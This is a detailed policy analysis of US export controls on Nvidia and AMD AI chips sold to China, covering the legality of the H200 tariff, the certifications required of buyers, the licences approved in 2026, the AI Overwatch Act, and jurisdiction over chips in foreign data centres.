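The tariff came after a simpler plan. In August 2025 President Trump openly offered Nvidia licences to sell its H20 to China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue in return. The H20 went to China directly from Asia, so the United States had no import to tax.

This conflicted with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences. The act bars any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group, regards a percentage of the licensed sales as such a fee.

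The plan's constitutional position was less clear. The Export Clause says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." An H20 that travelled from Taiwan to China did not depart from an American state. Some court decisions suggest that the clause would not protect it, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

Routing the H200 through the United States lets the government cite a tariff law to collect the money, and BIS collects no payment. But the chips now leave from American soil, which brings them much closer to what the Export Clause plainly covers and gives the government's opponents a better constitutional argument.

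### Is the tariff a tax on exports?

The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM sought a refund of a federal tax on premiums it had paid to foreign insurers to cover shipments abroad. The Court held that the government could not collect the tax on policies for goods in export transit, even though the tax applied to a wide range of insurance and did not single out exports.

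Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Court struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of cargo value as it applied to exports. The government had defended the charge as a user fee, meaning payment for a service. The Court replied that cargo value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port.

The government can argue that the H200 tariff is different because it falls on an import. Customs collects it when the chips arrive, before their journey to China begins. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, adds that the chips subject to the tariff may not be exactly the same as those sold to China. Some chips for American use might owe the duty, as in the example of the 20-megawatt data centre, while chips made in the United States and sold to China would not. The Supreme Court has allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as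 a tax on a company's entire net income.

Opponents point out that, in practice, the exemptions remove nearly everyone except exporters, and that chips bound for China enter the country only because BIS requires it. Dong argues that the tariff is therefore in substance a tax on exports, wherever the government collects it. The possibility of making the chips in the United States doesn't help the government's case much for now, since Fritz finds no American capacity to make either the H200 or the MI325X.

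The defence that the duty is a user fee looks weak. The administration does not appear to have offered it, the duty depends on the value of the chips, and a private laboratory does the testing and charges separately for it.

The ban on licence fees raises a similar dispute. Dong calls the duty the price of access to the licensing channel and argues that collecting it through customs instead of BIS makes no difference. Supporters of the tariff can correctly reply that it rests on a different law and is formally due whether or not BIS grants a licence. But an exporter can obtain the licence first and submit the laboratory's certificate later, so few companies would pay $7,500 a chip without knowing that BIS had approved the sale. The Congressional Research Service found no court decisions on what "in connection with" means in the ban.

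A third objection is that Section 232 does not authorise the tariff. In 1976, the Supreme Court allowed presidents to charge fees on imports under this law. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise tariffs, but noted that Section 232 did. Opponents therefore need to show that this duty does not adjust imports. They can point out that BIS's rule brings in chips that would not otherwise enter the country, and that the tariff then taxes them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

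Supporters answer that the duty encourages companies to make chips for export in the United States, and that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on such matters. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) is more neutral, but calls the link between the tariff and export licences a "novel use" of the law.

The opponents seem to be right that the tariff charges companies for selling to China. It is harder to predict whether a court would treat it as an export tax when its form is an import tariff. A broad semiconductor tariff of the kind Lutnick has described would improve the government's chances, because chips bound for China would then be one taxed import among many. Congress could repeal the ban on licence fees or rewrite Section 232, but it cannot remove the Export Clause objection, because it has no power to tax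 exports either.

### Who would sue

The only lawsuit the Congressional Research Service identified would not decide any of these questions. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on 14 January 2026 for access to company records about the payments (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

Nvidia is the most obvious plaintiff but has little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a loss by refusing the licences. Fritz adds that companies fear retaliation in unrelated matters, and notes that Nvidia publicly praised the arrangement as "a thoughtful balance".

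Others might have standing, the legal right to bring a case. Dong's list includes rival chipmakers such as Huawei, cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers, American buyers who face delays or higher prices, and states that tax Nvidia. Most states tax a share of a company's net income, so a federal charge that lowers Nvidia's income also lowers what they collect. The Congressional Research Service is less confident that anyone could establish standing.

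The Export Control Reform Act would also hinder a plaintiff, because it excludes BIS decisions from the ordinary form of court review. Dong thinks a case could still go ahead if it relied on the Constitution or on a clear statutory prohibition such as the fee ban. If nobody sues, the government could use the same method for other goods. For example, Fritz suggests it could require an American laboratory to certify medicines before a company sells them abroad.

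### What the detour gains and costs

The detour gives American officials direct power over the chips for a few days or weeks. Customs officers can open a crate, compare its contents with the paperwork and detain it if something looks wrong. They can seize the chips if the exporter has broken the law. The route also creates an import record and an export record, and if the export record listed fewer chips, that would show that some had stayed behind.

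Routing chips through the United States is most useful when officials learn of a problem after approving a sale. Suppose BIS approves a sale in March and learns in April that the buyer is a front for a sanctioned company. Officials can stop the chips the same day if they are in a California warehouse, but if they are at an airport in Taiwan, the United States needs help from the Taiwanese authorities or the companies handling the shipment. Nvidia would almost certainly cooperate, so the advantage is greater with distributors that have no presence in the United States.

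The US government's power to stop a shipment on suspicion ends when the aircraft leaves for China. The government could also use this power in a trade dispute, and a Chinese buyer has to allow for that when it places an order.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the extra time or freight, so the costs are harder to establish, but a rough calculation suggests they are small. The 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. If each server weighed 130 kilograms, the total would be 1,625 tonnes, and at $10 per kilogram the extra freight would cost about $16 million. A two-week delay would tie up $3 billion of goods, which at 8% annual interest would cost about $9 million. The two costs total less than 1% of the value of the chips. Shipping boards without the rest of the server would reduce the freight cost further.

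This sum leaves out some costs. Workers have to unpack, mount and repack the sample, and each extra transfer risks damage or theft. The buyer also loses two weeks of use. For a chip with a four-year working life, that is another 1%, and it matters more to a company in a hurry to train a model. Even so, the $750 million duty is many times larger than all these costs together.

The government could therefore get most of the security benefit without the tariff by keeping the test and the requirement that chips ship from the United States, but refunding the duty when they leave, as drawback normally does. Inspection would then add perhaps 2% or 3% to the cost of an H200.

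The 25% duty also affects where companies put their chips. An H200 that goes directly from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia never enters the United States and owes no American duty. For a chip with a customs value of $30,000, the duty adds $7,500 to the cost of delivery to Shanghai, which gives Chinese companies a reason to look for computing power abroad.

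## What the buyer must promise and how licences have been granted

An exporter who wants case-by-case review must also make several certifications to BIS about American supply, the size of the trade, and the buyer's customers and security. BIS receives the buyer's own promises only through the exporter, who must collect them from the ultimate consignee.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to "confirm" that the chips are not for military use, but for customer screening the exporter only has to obtain a description of the buyer's procedures and pass it on.

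### American orders first

The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product. The exporter may not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay an American customer's existing or new order for any of the exporter's advanced chips. Nvidia would have to hold back H200s for a customer in Shanghai if the sale delayed Blackwell chips for a customer in Texas. The rule allows for normal lead times but doesn't define "normal". If American customers usually wait nine months for a Blackwell server, a nine-month wait is presumably not a delay.

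The exporter must also certify that production for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users. This is hard to prove or disprove because it depends on what the foundry would have made instead. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so in principle much of the same equipment could make either. Nvidia could truthfully certify that it had diverted nothing if it was selling old stock or had booked extra capacity for China. The foundry condition leaves out memory and packaging, which can also be scarce, but the promise not to delay American orders should cover those shortages.

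### The 50% cap

The binding text limits the total TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau to half the total TPP of the same chip that US customers have received for use in the United States. Suppose US customers have received 1 million H200s by the date of the application. At a TPP of 15,832 each, the total is about 15.83 billion, so the cap is about 7.92 billion, or 500,000 H200s. If 300,000 have already gone to China, the exporter can apply to send up to 200,000 more.

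In its explanation of the rule, BIS describes the cap in terms of shipments instead of TPP. The two versions give the same answer for a single model, because every H200 has the same TPP. They could differ if BIS pooled several models. Suppose an exporter has shipped 100,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 100,000 with a TPP of 8,000 to US customers:

| How BIS applies the cap | Most of the faster chips the exporter could send to China |
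|---|---|
| Both models together, by number of chips | 100,000 |
| Both models together, by TPP | 75,000 |
| Each model separately, by either measure | 50,000 |

The binding text compares exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", which suggests a separate cap for each model. If so, the rule sets no overall limit on computing power for China. AMD's MI325X has its own allowance, and so would an older chip that qualifies, such as Nvidia's H100.

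The count of US shipments starts when the chip first went to commercial customers and ends on the date of the application, so it includes chips that American companies have since retired. A distributor applying for a licence would need Nvidia's sales figures, because its own records would not show the national total.

Both published estimates of the H200 allowance are based on figures from the think tank CNAS. Its ceiling of 850,000 implies that US customers have received 1.7 million. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites CNAS for an estimate of about 2 million sold in the United States, which would raise the ceiling to 1 million. Neither is an official count, although Nvidia must give BIS the actual number when it applies. In TPP, 850,000 H200s equal about 374,000 Blackwell B200s.

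### Who may use the chips

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. BIS defines military users to include the armed forces, the national police and anyone whose activities are intended to support military uses. The transaction must not involve a company on the Entity List, BIS's main trade blacklist. None of these parties may use the chips remotely either.

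To support that last promise, the buyer must describe its "Know Your Customer" procedures, which are its checks on who its customers are. The exporter must also describe the physical security at the buyer's premises. BIS sets no minimum standard for either, such as a particular identity check or a guard. Its officials decide during the licence review whether the arrangements are good enough.

If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list the intended remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The list must also include users elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. For a Chinese cloud company, this could mean nearly every customer. The rule does not explain how to update the list when a new customer signs up after the licence is issued, though BIS could cover this in the licence conditions.

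Cloud companies must make two further promises about the models their customers train. First, neither they nor their customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can copy and run them. Second, the cloud company will not give a prohibited party remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

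It is unclear how either promise applies to ordinary commercial practice. Alibaba, one of the approved buyers, has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Publishing a model trained on licensed H200s would seem to transfer its weights to many undisclosed people. But "end user" in export law normally means someone who uses the exported goods, and a person who downloads a model does not use the H200s. The promise about remote access is stricter, since a blacklisted company could use a public chatbot through an employee's personal account. To be sure of keeping this promise, a buyer would have to check the identity and employer of every user of its chatbot.

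### Which promises BIS can check

BIS commits to confirming the "relevant elements" of the certifications but does not specify which elements those are. It can check a promise most easily when the evidence is in the United States.

| Promise | Main evidence | How well BIS can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Exports stay within the 50% cap | Sales and customs records | Well |
| No delay to American orders | Order books, complaints from customers | Fairly well |
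| No diversion of foundry capacity | Production plans of Nvidia and TSMC | Poorly, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise |
| No blacklisted company in the transaction | Entity List, Chinese company registers | Well for names, poorly for hidden owners |
| Physical security | The buyer's description, a site visit | Only with access to the site |
| No military use | The buyer's records of what it runs | Mostly the buyer's word |
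| Complete list of remote users | The buyer's customer accounts | Mostly the buyer's word |
| No unauthorised transfer of weights | The buyer's network records | Almost entirely the buyer's word |

The last promise is the hardest to check because someone can copy a model's weights without moving a chip. An inspector could find every H200 in its proper rack and still not know whether anyone had copied the weights elsewhere.

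A buyer may still keep promises that BIS can't check, but this depends a great deal on who the buyer is. Tencent, for example, would risk its future supply of American chips if an employee or a foreign intelligence service exposed a breach. That risk would deter a new company with no other business much less, because its owners could abandon it and register another.

### Approvals in 2026

US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential, so the first accounts of who had obtained licences came from the press. By mid-May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared H200 sales to about 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, which draws on a Reuters report. Each licence covered up to 75,000 chips.

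Ferreira (2026), in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, reported that the telecoms company ZTE had joined the licensed buyers by July. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, also described a growing number of licensed buyers that month. ZTE is a surprising choice for a system that relies on promises, because it pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran, and BIS found in 2018 that it had made false statements about disciplining the employees involved.

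Much better evidence appeared on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing information about Nvidia and AMD chips. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The department had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They include 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

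The department approved about a quarter of the chips requested, but some applications may still have been pending, and sellers may have requested more than they expected to sell. The approved total is slightly above CNAS's ceiling of 850,000, but BIS did not necessarily break its own cap. The cap limits exports, which have been far lower, and the approvals include AMD chips and began before the January rule took effect.

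The records also cast some doubt on James's August report of an allowance of up to 100,000 chips per company. They fit the earlier figure of 75,000 per licence better, since Alibaba received exactly that number and the Tencent group exactly twice as many. However, BIS may have granted larger licences after May.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four of these companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. The promise that no military user will have the chips relies on BIS's definitions, which do not refer to the Pentagon's list, so being listed does not necessarily conflict with it. Nor does being listed by itself bar a company from buying American goods. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, adds that some of the approved companies were added to the list only after they had their licences.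 But Tencent, which calls its inclusion a mistake, had been on it since January 2025, so BIS was willing to license at least one company that another part of the government had already linked to the Chinese military.

Other departments also review licence applications, and they appear to have objected to some of these sales. Two of the people who told The Information about Kessler's pressure on staff also said he sometimes had staff approve exports over those objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

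The president had publicly promised the sales, so pressure to move quickly is not surprising. The overruled objections are more worrying, because many of the buyer's promises can't be checked later and the review is the best chance to question them. The Defense Department, for example, may know things about a buyer's military customers that BIS does not. But the account relies on unnamed sources and does not identify the disputed sales, so it is impossible to judge whether the objections were sound.

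The approvals may matter less for now than one would expect from their number. Stanciuc also reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that it had stopped selling China licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200.

### New Matrix and Maginfra

Two little-known companies also passed the review. One of them, New Matrix, obtained permission in 2026 to build H200s into AI servers. For *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a New York Times investigation that Gazete Oksijen published in Turkish, reporters visited the company's registered address in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. The building was an empty shell with wires hanging in place of lights, and its directory did not list New Matrix. The reporters found little evidence that the company, then 17 months old, existed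 in China.

Company records connect New Matrix's owner to a Chinese private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund, but the US government has made no such finding. Newtalk names the other company as Maginfra, which the New York Times had investigated in September. Maginfra's office was also empty, according to Tom's Hardware, and receptionists at both addresses did not know of the companies. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure buyers followed the licence terms.

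BIS was relying on these companies to keep track of valuable chips, and a visit to their registered addresses before it approved them would have raised obvious questions. An empty office does not prove that a company is a front, since a business can register at one address and work at another, and a server assembler might use a contractor's factory.

The case also shows two gaps in the certifications. One is that the exporter has to describe physical security only for the ultimate consignee. A company that builds servers and passes them to a data centre may not be the ultimate consignee, even though it holds the chips for weeks. BIS can ask about this assembler during its review, but the rule does not require the exporter to provide information about the assembler's premises unprompted.

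The second gap concerns ownership. The exporter must confirm that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List, but an investor in one of those parties is not necessarily a party itself. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended the list to companies at least half owned by those on it, but suspended it for a year from November. A majority-owned subsidiary of a fund on the list could therefore pass the check in early 2026 if the subsidiary was not listed itself.

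### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from the Commerce Department. The AI Overwatch Act, led in the Senate by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

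BIS already reviews applications for Blackwell chips under a presumption of denial, so the ban would have little immediate effect on trade. It would mainly prevent the administration from relaxing that policy on its own. BIS relaxed its licensing policy for the H200 in January without a public comment period, and it could do the same for Blackwell. Under the act, BIS would have to wait for the ban to expire or persuade Congress to lift it. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so the ban should leave the January rule and its certifications in place.

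The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would also let Congress review chip licences. The government would notify Congress before a licence took effect, and lawmakers would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. Negotiators may have changed this procedure since then. The committee's procedure resembles the existing review of major arms sales, which suggests that Congress would rarely stop a licence. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

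The review could still be useful because lawmakers would see the buyers' names in time to object. Mast published the licensing data about six months after the last approvals it covers. Under a 30-day review, committee staff could have compared the names with the Pentagon's list or looked up New Matrix in a Chinese company register. They would be less able to judge whether a well-known company would keep its promises about military use, since they would be relying on much the same paperwork as BIS.

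Supporters of the ban can point out that a B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200. They can also argue that a fixed ban would give companies and allied governments a steadier policy after the reversals over the H20. That steadiness would be temporary, because if the ban began in December 2026, its minimum term would end in June 2028, when Blackwell would be an ageing product and the pressure to sell it would probably be greater.

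Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long favoured looser controls. The commercial argument against the ban is that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips will buy Chinese ones, and their engineers will write software for those instead. A ban also takes away something the president could bargain with in trade talks. The review would delay each sale by up to a month. Nvidia could plan around that, but companies might be more reluctant to give BIS candid commercial information if it also went to Congress, especially now that a committee chairman has published some of it.

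The commercial argument against the ban is weaker than the one against export controls in general. Nvidia can't realistically expect Blackwell licences for China under the present policy, so it would mostly lose the chance of a future change. The president would lose more, namely the option of offering Beijing Blackwell sales as a concession. People who distrust such deals will see that as the act's main benefit.

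Backers of the AI OVERWATCH Act attached it to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Senator Banks got it into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) notes that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill.

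The Business Times reports that Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's defence bill. This time, support for tighter controls grew after senators questioned Huang in early December about whether he had knowingly helped to divert chips to China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed before that hearing to let the act into the bill. Two related measures went in with it: the Chip Security Act, which concerns checks on chips after delivery, and the Match Act.

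The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Business Times expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. Until the bill becomes law, the ban has no legal force and BIS still decides whether to allow Blackwell sales to China.

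## Keeping chips under one country's jurisdiction while they work abroad

A government that doubts a foreign buyer's promises can require the chips to stay with a company under its own courts' jurisdiction. US officials, for example, could then still give orders about chips running in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi. How much those orders achieve depends on where the chips are, the nationalities of their owner and operator, and any licence conditions that still apply abroad.

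### Four ties and four governments

Suppose a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, holds 10,000 Nvidia chips. A Japanese leasing company owns them and a French cloud company runs them. BIS approved the shipment under a licence that forbids resale and provides for inspections. Each tie leads to a different government:

| Tie | Government | Could it switch the chips off? | Could it inspect them? | Could it get them returned? |
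|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | Malaysia | Yes, by closing the site or cutting the power | Yes, under its own law | It can let them leave or hold them at customs |
| Owner | Japan | Only by making the owner use its rights under the lease | Only if the lease gives the owner access | It can press the owner to reclaim them |
| Operator | France | Yes, by ordering the operator to shut them down | It can demand the operator's records | No |
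| Licence | United States | It can make further use unlawful and stop future supply | Only if Malaysia allows the visit | It can demand it and threaten penalties |

Malaysia is in the strongest position because its police can enter the building. The other three governments must act through a company, and each needs a domestic law authorising the order. The American position is even less direct. US rules forbid anyone to use or service a chip they know was exported illegally, but the French operator would obey mainly because it wants more chips later.

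In autumn 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Each government relied on its control of the territory where Nexperia operated, and neither the company's owner nor its head office could overrule them.

The other dispute concerned an operator, Microsoft. In July 2025 it cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The cutoff did not require any foreign official to enter a building in India. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services.

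An operator's cooperation also matters because Nvidia's chips, according to the company, contain no kill switch. Stopping them remotely requires the operator's passwords and software. A rule based only on ownership could therefore leave the exporting state with legal title but no quick way to enforce it.

### When a subsidiary counts as Chinese

The headquarters rule is the presumption of denial that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept for sales to companies outside China with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. BIS follows the chain of ownership to the top, so it treats a Malaysian company as Chinese if the company belongs to a Singaporean holding company owned by a Cayman Islands company run from Beijing.

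If a licence application falls under both the policy for Chinese-owned companies and another policy, the policy for Chinese-owned companies applies, wherever the data centre is. A Chinese-owned buyer in Johor therefore cannot benefit from a more lenient policy for Malaysia.

The rule assumes that a parent's home government can give orders to the whole group. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would address this concern by requiring BIS to explain, before approving a licence, how its conditions deal with laws, such as China's, that require companies to assist their country's security services. A Malaysian court might protect the subsidiary from a Chinese order, but an executive in Beijing would probably have passed the order on by phone before the court acted.

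The test is simple to apply to a company like Alibaba but harder for one with mixed ownership, because the January rule does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". A Malaysian firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder may have no Chinese parent, even if that shareholder has great influence. A company can also move its head office, as the AI start-up Manus did from China to Singapore in 2025. If the move is genuine and no Chinese parent remains, the rule's terms no longer cover the company.

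BIS advisories of May 2025 require industry to screen for hidden Chinese ownership, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks. A chip distributor may find this difficult when a buyer's shareholders are private funds.

For about a year, companies were also unsure whether the licence requirement for Chinese firms abroad still applied. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included this requirement. When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule that May, it did not clarify whether the requirement survived. Purchase orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, then surged. FDD doesn't claim to know how many chips went to Chinese firms, and the surge doesn't show this because the region was building data centres for many customers. BIS confirmed the requirement on 31 May 2026.

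The headquarters rule applies to companies that acquire chips, so it does not address the separate problem of Chinese firms renting computing from someone else's data centre.

### The shares in the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule was the most detailed attempt so far to base jurisdiction over chips on both who owns them and where they are. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it exempted 18 allies from the restrictions, capped exports to about 120 other countries, and barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says one aim was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

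A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become a universal validated end user. After one approval it could install chips in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return it had to respect limits on where its computing power stood:

- At least 75% had to be in the United States and the 18 allied countries.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group.
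- A company with its headquarters in the United States also had to keep at least 50% at home.

For an approved company with 100,000 identical chips, the limits work out as follows:

| Location | American company | Company from an allied country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50,000 | No separate minimum |
| United States and allies together | At least 75,000 | At least 75,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 25,000 | At most 25,000 |
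| Any one other country | At most 7,000 | At most 7,000 |

An American company with 100,000 chips could thus put 50,000 in Virginia, 25,000 in Japan and 7,000 each in Malaysia, India and Brazil. The remaining 4,000 would have to go to a fourth country outside the allied group or stay inside it. The company couldn't send Malaysia all 25,000 of the chips not in Virginia or Japan, even if electricity were cheapest there.

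Because the rule counted TPP instead of chips, a company could place more chips in Malaysia by sending its older ones. If half the fleet were H200s and half were Blackwell B200s, the total TPP would be about 2.59 billion (50,000 × 15,832 + 50,000 × 36,000). Seven per cent of that is about 181 million, enough for 11,458 H200s or 5,039 B200s in one country.

The limits also tied growth abroad to growth at home. To expand its Malaysian site from 7,000 chips to 20,000, a company whose chips were all identical would need about 286,000 worldwide (20,000 ÷ 0.07). Only the largest cloud companies could build on that scale, which gave them an advantage over both smaller American rivals and local ones.

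A company from a country outside the allied group could instead seek approval as a national validated end user, which allowed it up to the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia H100s in one country by the end of 2027. Buyers without either status mostly shared a national quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over the same period, though small orders did not count against it.

### What replaced the shares

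Companies never had to meet the shares because BIS dropped enforcement in May 2025. BIS also promised to replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Jenner & Block quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and Kharon reports that BIS also objected to "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status.

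While the rule remained formally in place, companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about complying with it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A cautious company might have kept to the 7% limit in case a later government enforced it, while a competitor ignored the limit and built a much larger site abroad. By the time BIS repealed the rule, large projects had gone ahead in the Gulf.

BIS's replacement, the November 2026 rule, which exempts American-owned companies, depends more on ownership and has no equivalent of the 75% and 7% shares. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025) predicted that the concerns behind the diffusion rule would keep motivating Trump administration officials. Concern about Chinese access clearly has, but the administration has been much more willing to let American companies build abroad.

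### Approval for a whole data centre

A validated end user is a foreign buyer that the US government has vetted in advance, so it can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS has used this status since 2007, mostly for factories, and extended it to data centres in autumn 2024. Mince (2025), in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, lists an update to the data centre programme among the diffusion rule's main parts. The update created the universal and national versions of the status.

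Under the 2024 rules, an applicant had to describe its owners, its customers, its physical and computer security, and its plans for keeping out prohibited users. It also had to accept visits from American officials and report regularly on its chips. The host government might also have to give assurances. In the Johor example, BIS would examine the location, the owner and the operator together before any chips arrived, which is a much better time to ask about a hidden shareholder than after delivery.

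A committee of several US departments can grant validated status only by unanimous vote but can withdraw it by majority vote. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, which had relied on it to import American equipment. BIS later gave the companies annual licences instead. A data centre that lost its status would keep its chips but might be unable to replace them when they failed.

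### Who owns and runs the Gulf data centres

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and both have long done business with Chinese technology companies. The United States has approved chips for them case by case, and the chips' ties to US jurisdiction vary by project.

Microsoft's arrangement keeps the most ties to American jurisdiction. In November 2025 the company said it had obtained licences that September to send newer chips equivalent to 60,400 Nvidia A100s to the UAE. Microsoft owns and operates its computing there, although Khazna, a local data centre company, is providing some of the buildings. The UAE therefore controls only the territory, and US officials can send an order to Microsoft's head office in Washington state.

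Khazna belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 is also building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. American companies would therefore operate a site controlled by a company close to the host government. The partners' announcement in May 2025 did not specify who would own the chips, so it is hard to judge who could lawfully remove them.

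In November 2025 the Commerce Department went further and authorised G42 and Humain to buy chips themselves. Humain belongs to the Saudi state's Public Investment Fund. Each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a Blackwell product. If each GB300 has the B300's TPP of 54,000, each company's allowance has the processing power of about 119,000 H200s. Alibaba's approval for 75,000 chips in China covers considerably less processing power.

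For chips that G42 or Humain owns and runs, the licence is the only strong tie to the United States. The Commerce Department announced that both companies had to meet "rigorous" security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor, but the announcement did not include the detailed conditions. If either company broke the requirements, the United States could stop further deliveries and withdraw technical support. It could have an American manager turn off the machines only if the company had agreed to keep one on site.

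Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary plan for the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Under the diffusion rule's 7% limit, the American companies would have needed about 5.7 million comparable chips between them to put one year's share of 400,000 in the UAE. The rule's percentage limits would have made plans of this size very difficult, which may be one reason the administration disliked the limits.

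### Trusted American owners in the AI Overwatch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would give American companies a broader exemption that combines three of the ties. It would lift two of BIS's main licence requirements for an advanced chip if the chip is bound for a country that is not "of concern" and stays under the "ownership and control" of a trusted US person once it is in operation. A person here can be a company, and its subsidiaries also qualify.

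BIS would have 90 days to consult the public and write standards for trusted status. The bill requires these standards to include:

- security measures for buildings, networks, remote access, repair and disposal;
- a ban on placing a majority of the company's total TPP outside the United States;
- a 10% limit on ownership from countries of concern;
- a preference for suppliers that support American chip manufacturing;
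- yearly audits or attestations.

In the Johor example, the chips would not qualify because a Japanese company owns them and a French one runs them. They would qualify if a trusted American company took over both roles, even if the chips stayed in the same building. But if G42 bought chips and hired Oracle to run them, having an American operator would not be enough.

The majority rule would let a company with 100,000 identical chips keep up to 50,000 abroad. The bill sets no limit for any one country, so all 50,000 could be in the UAE, about seven times as many as the diffusion rule would have permitted there. BIS could add a country limit when writing the standards, but the bill does not require one.

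The Senate's version, introduced in April 2026, closes two gaps. The House text caps the stake of "any entity" from a country of concern at 10%, which might let several Chinese investors hold 10% each. The Senate text limits them to "an aggregate 10 percent". The House text also excludes only six named countries from the exemption, while the Senate text excludes every country under a US arms embargo, including Iraq and Myanmar, which are not among the six. The Senate version also adds customer checks to the required standards.

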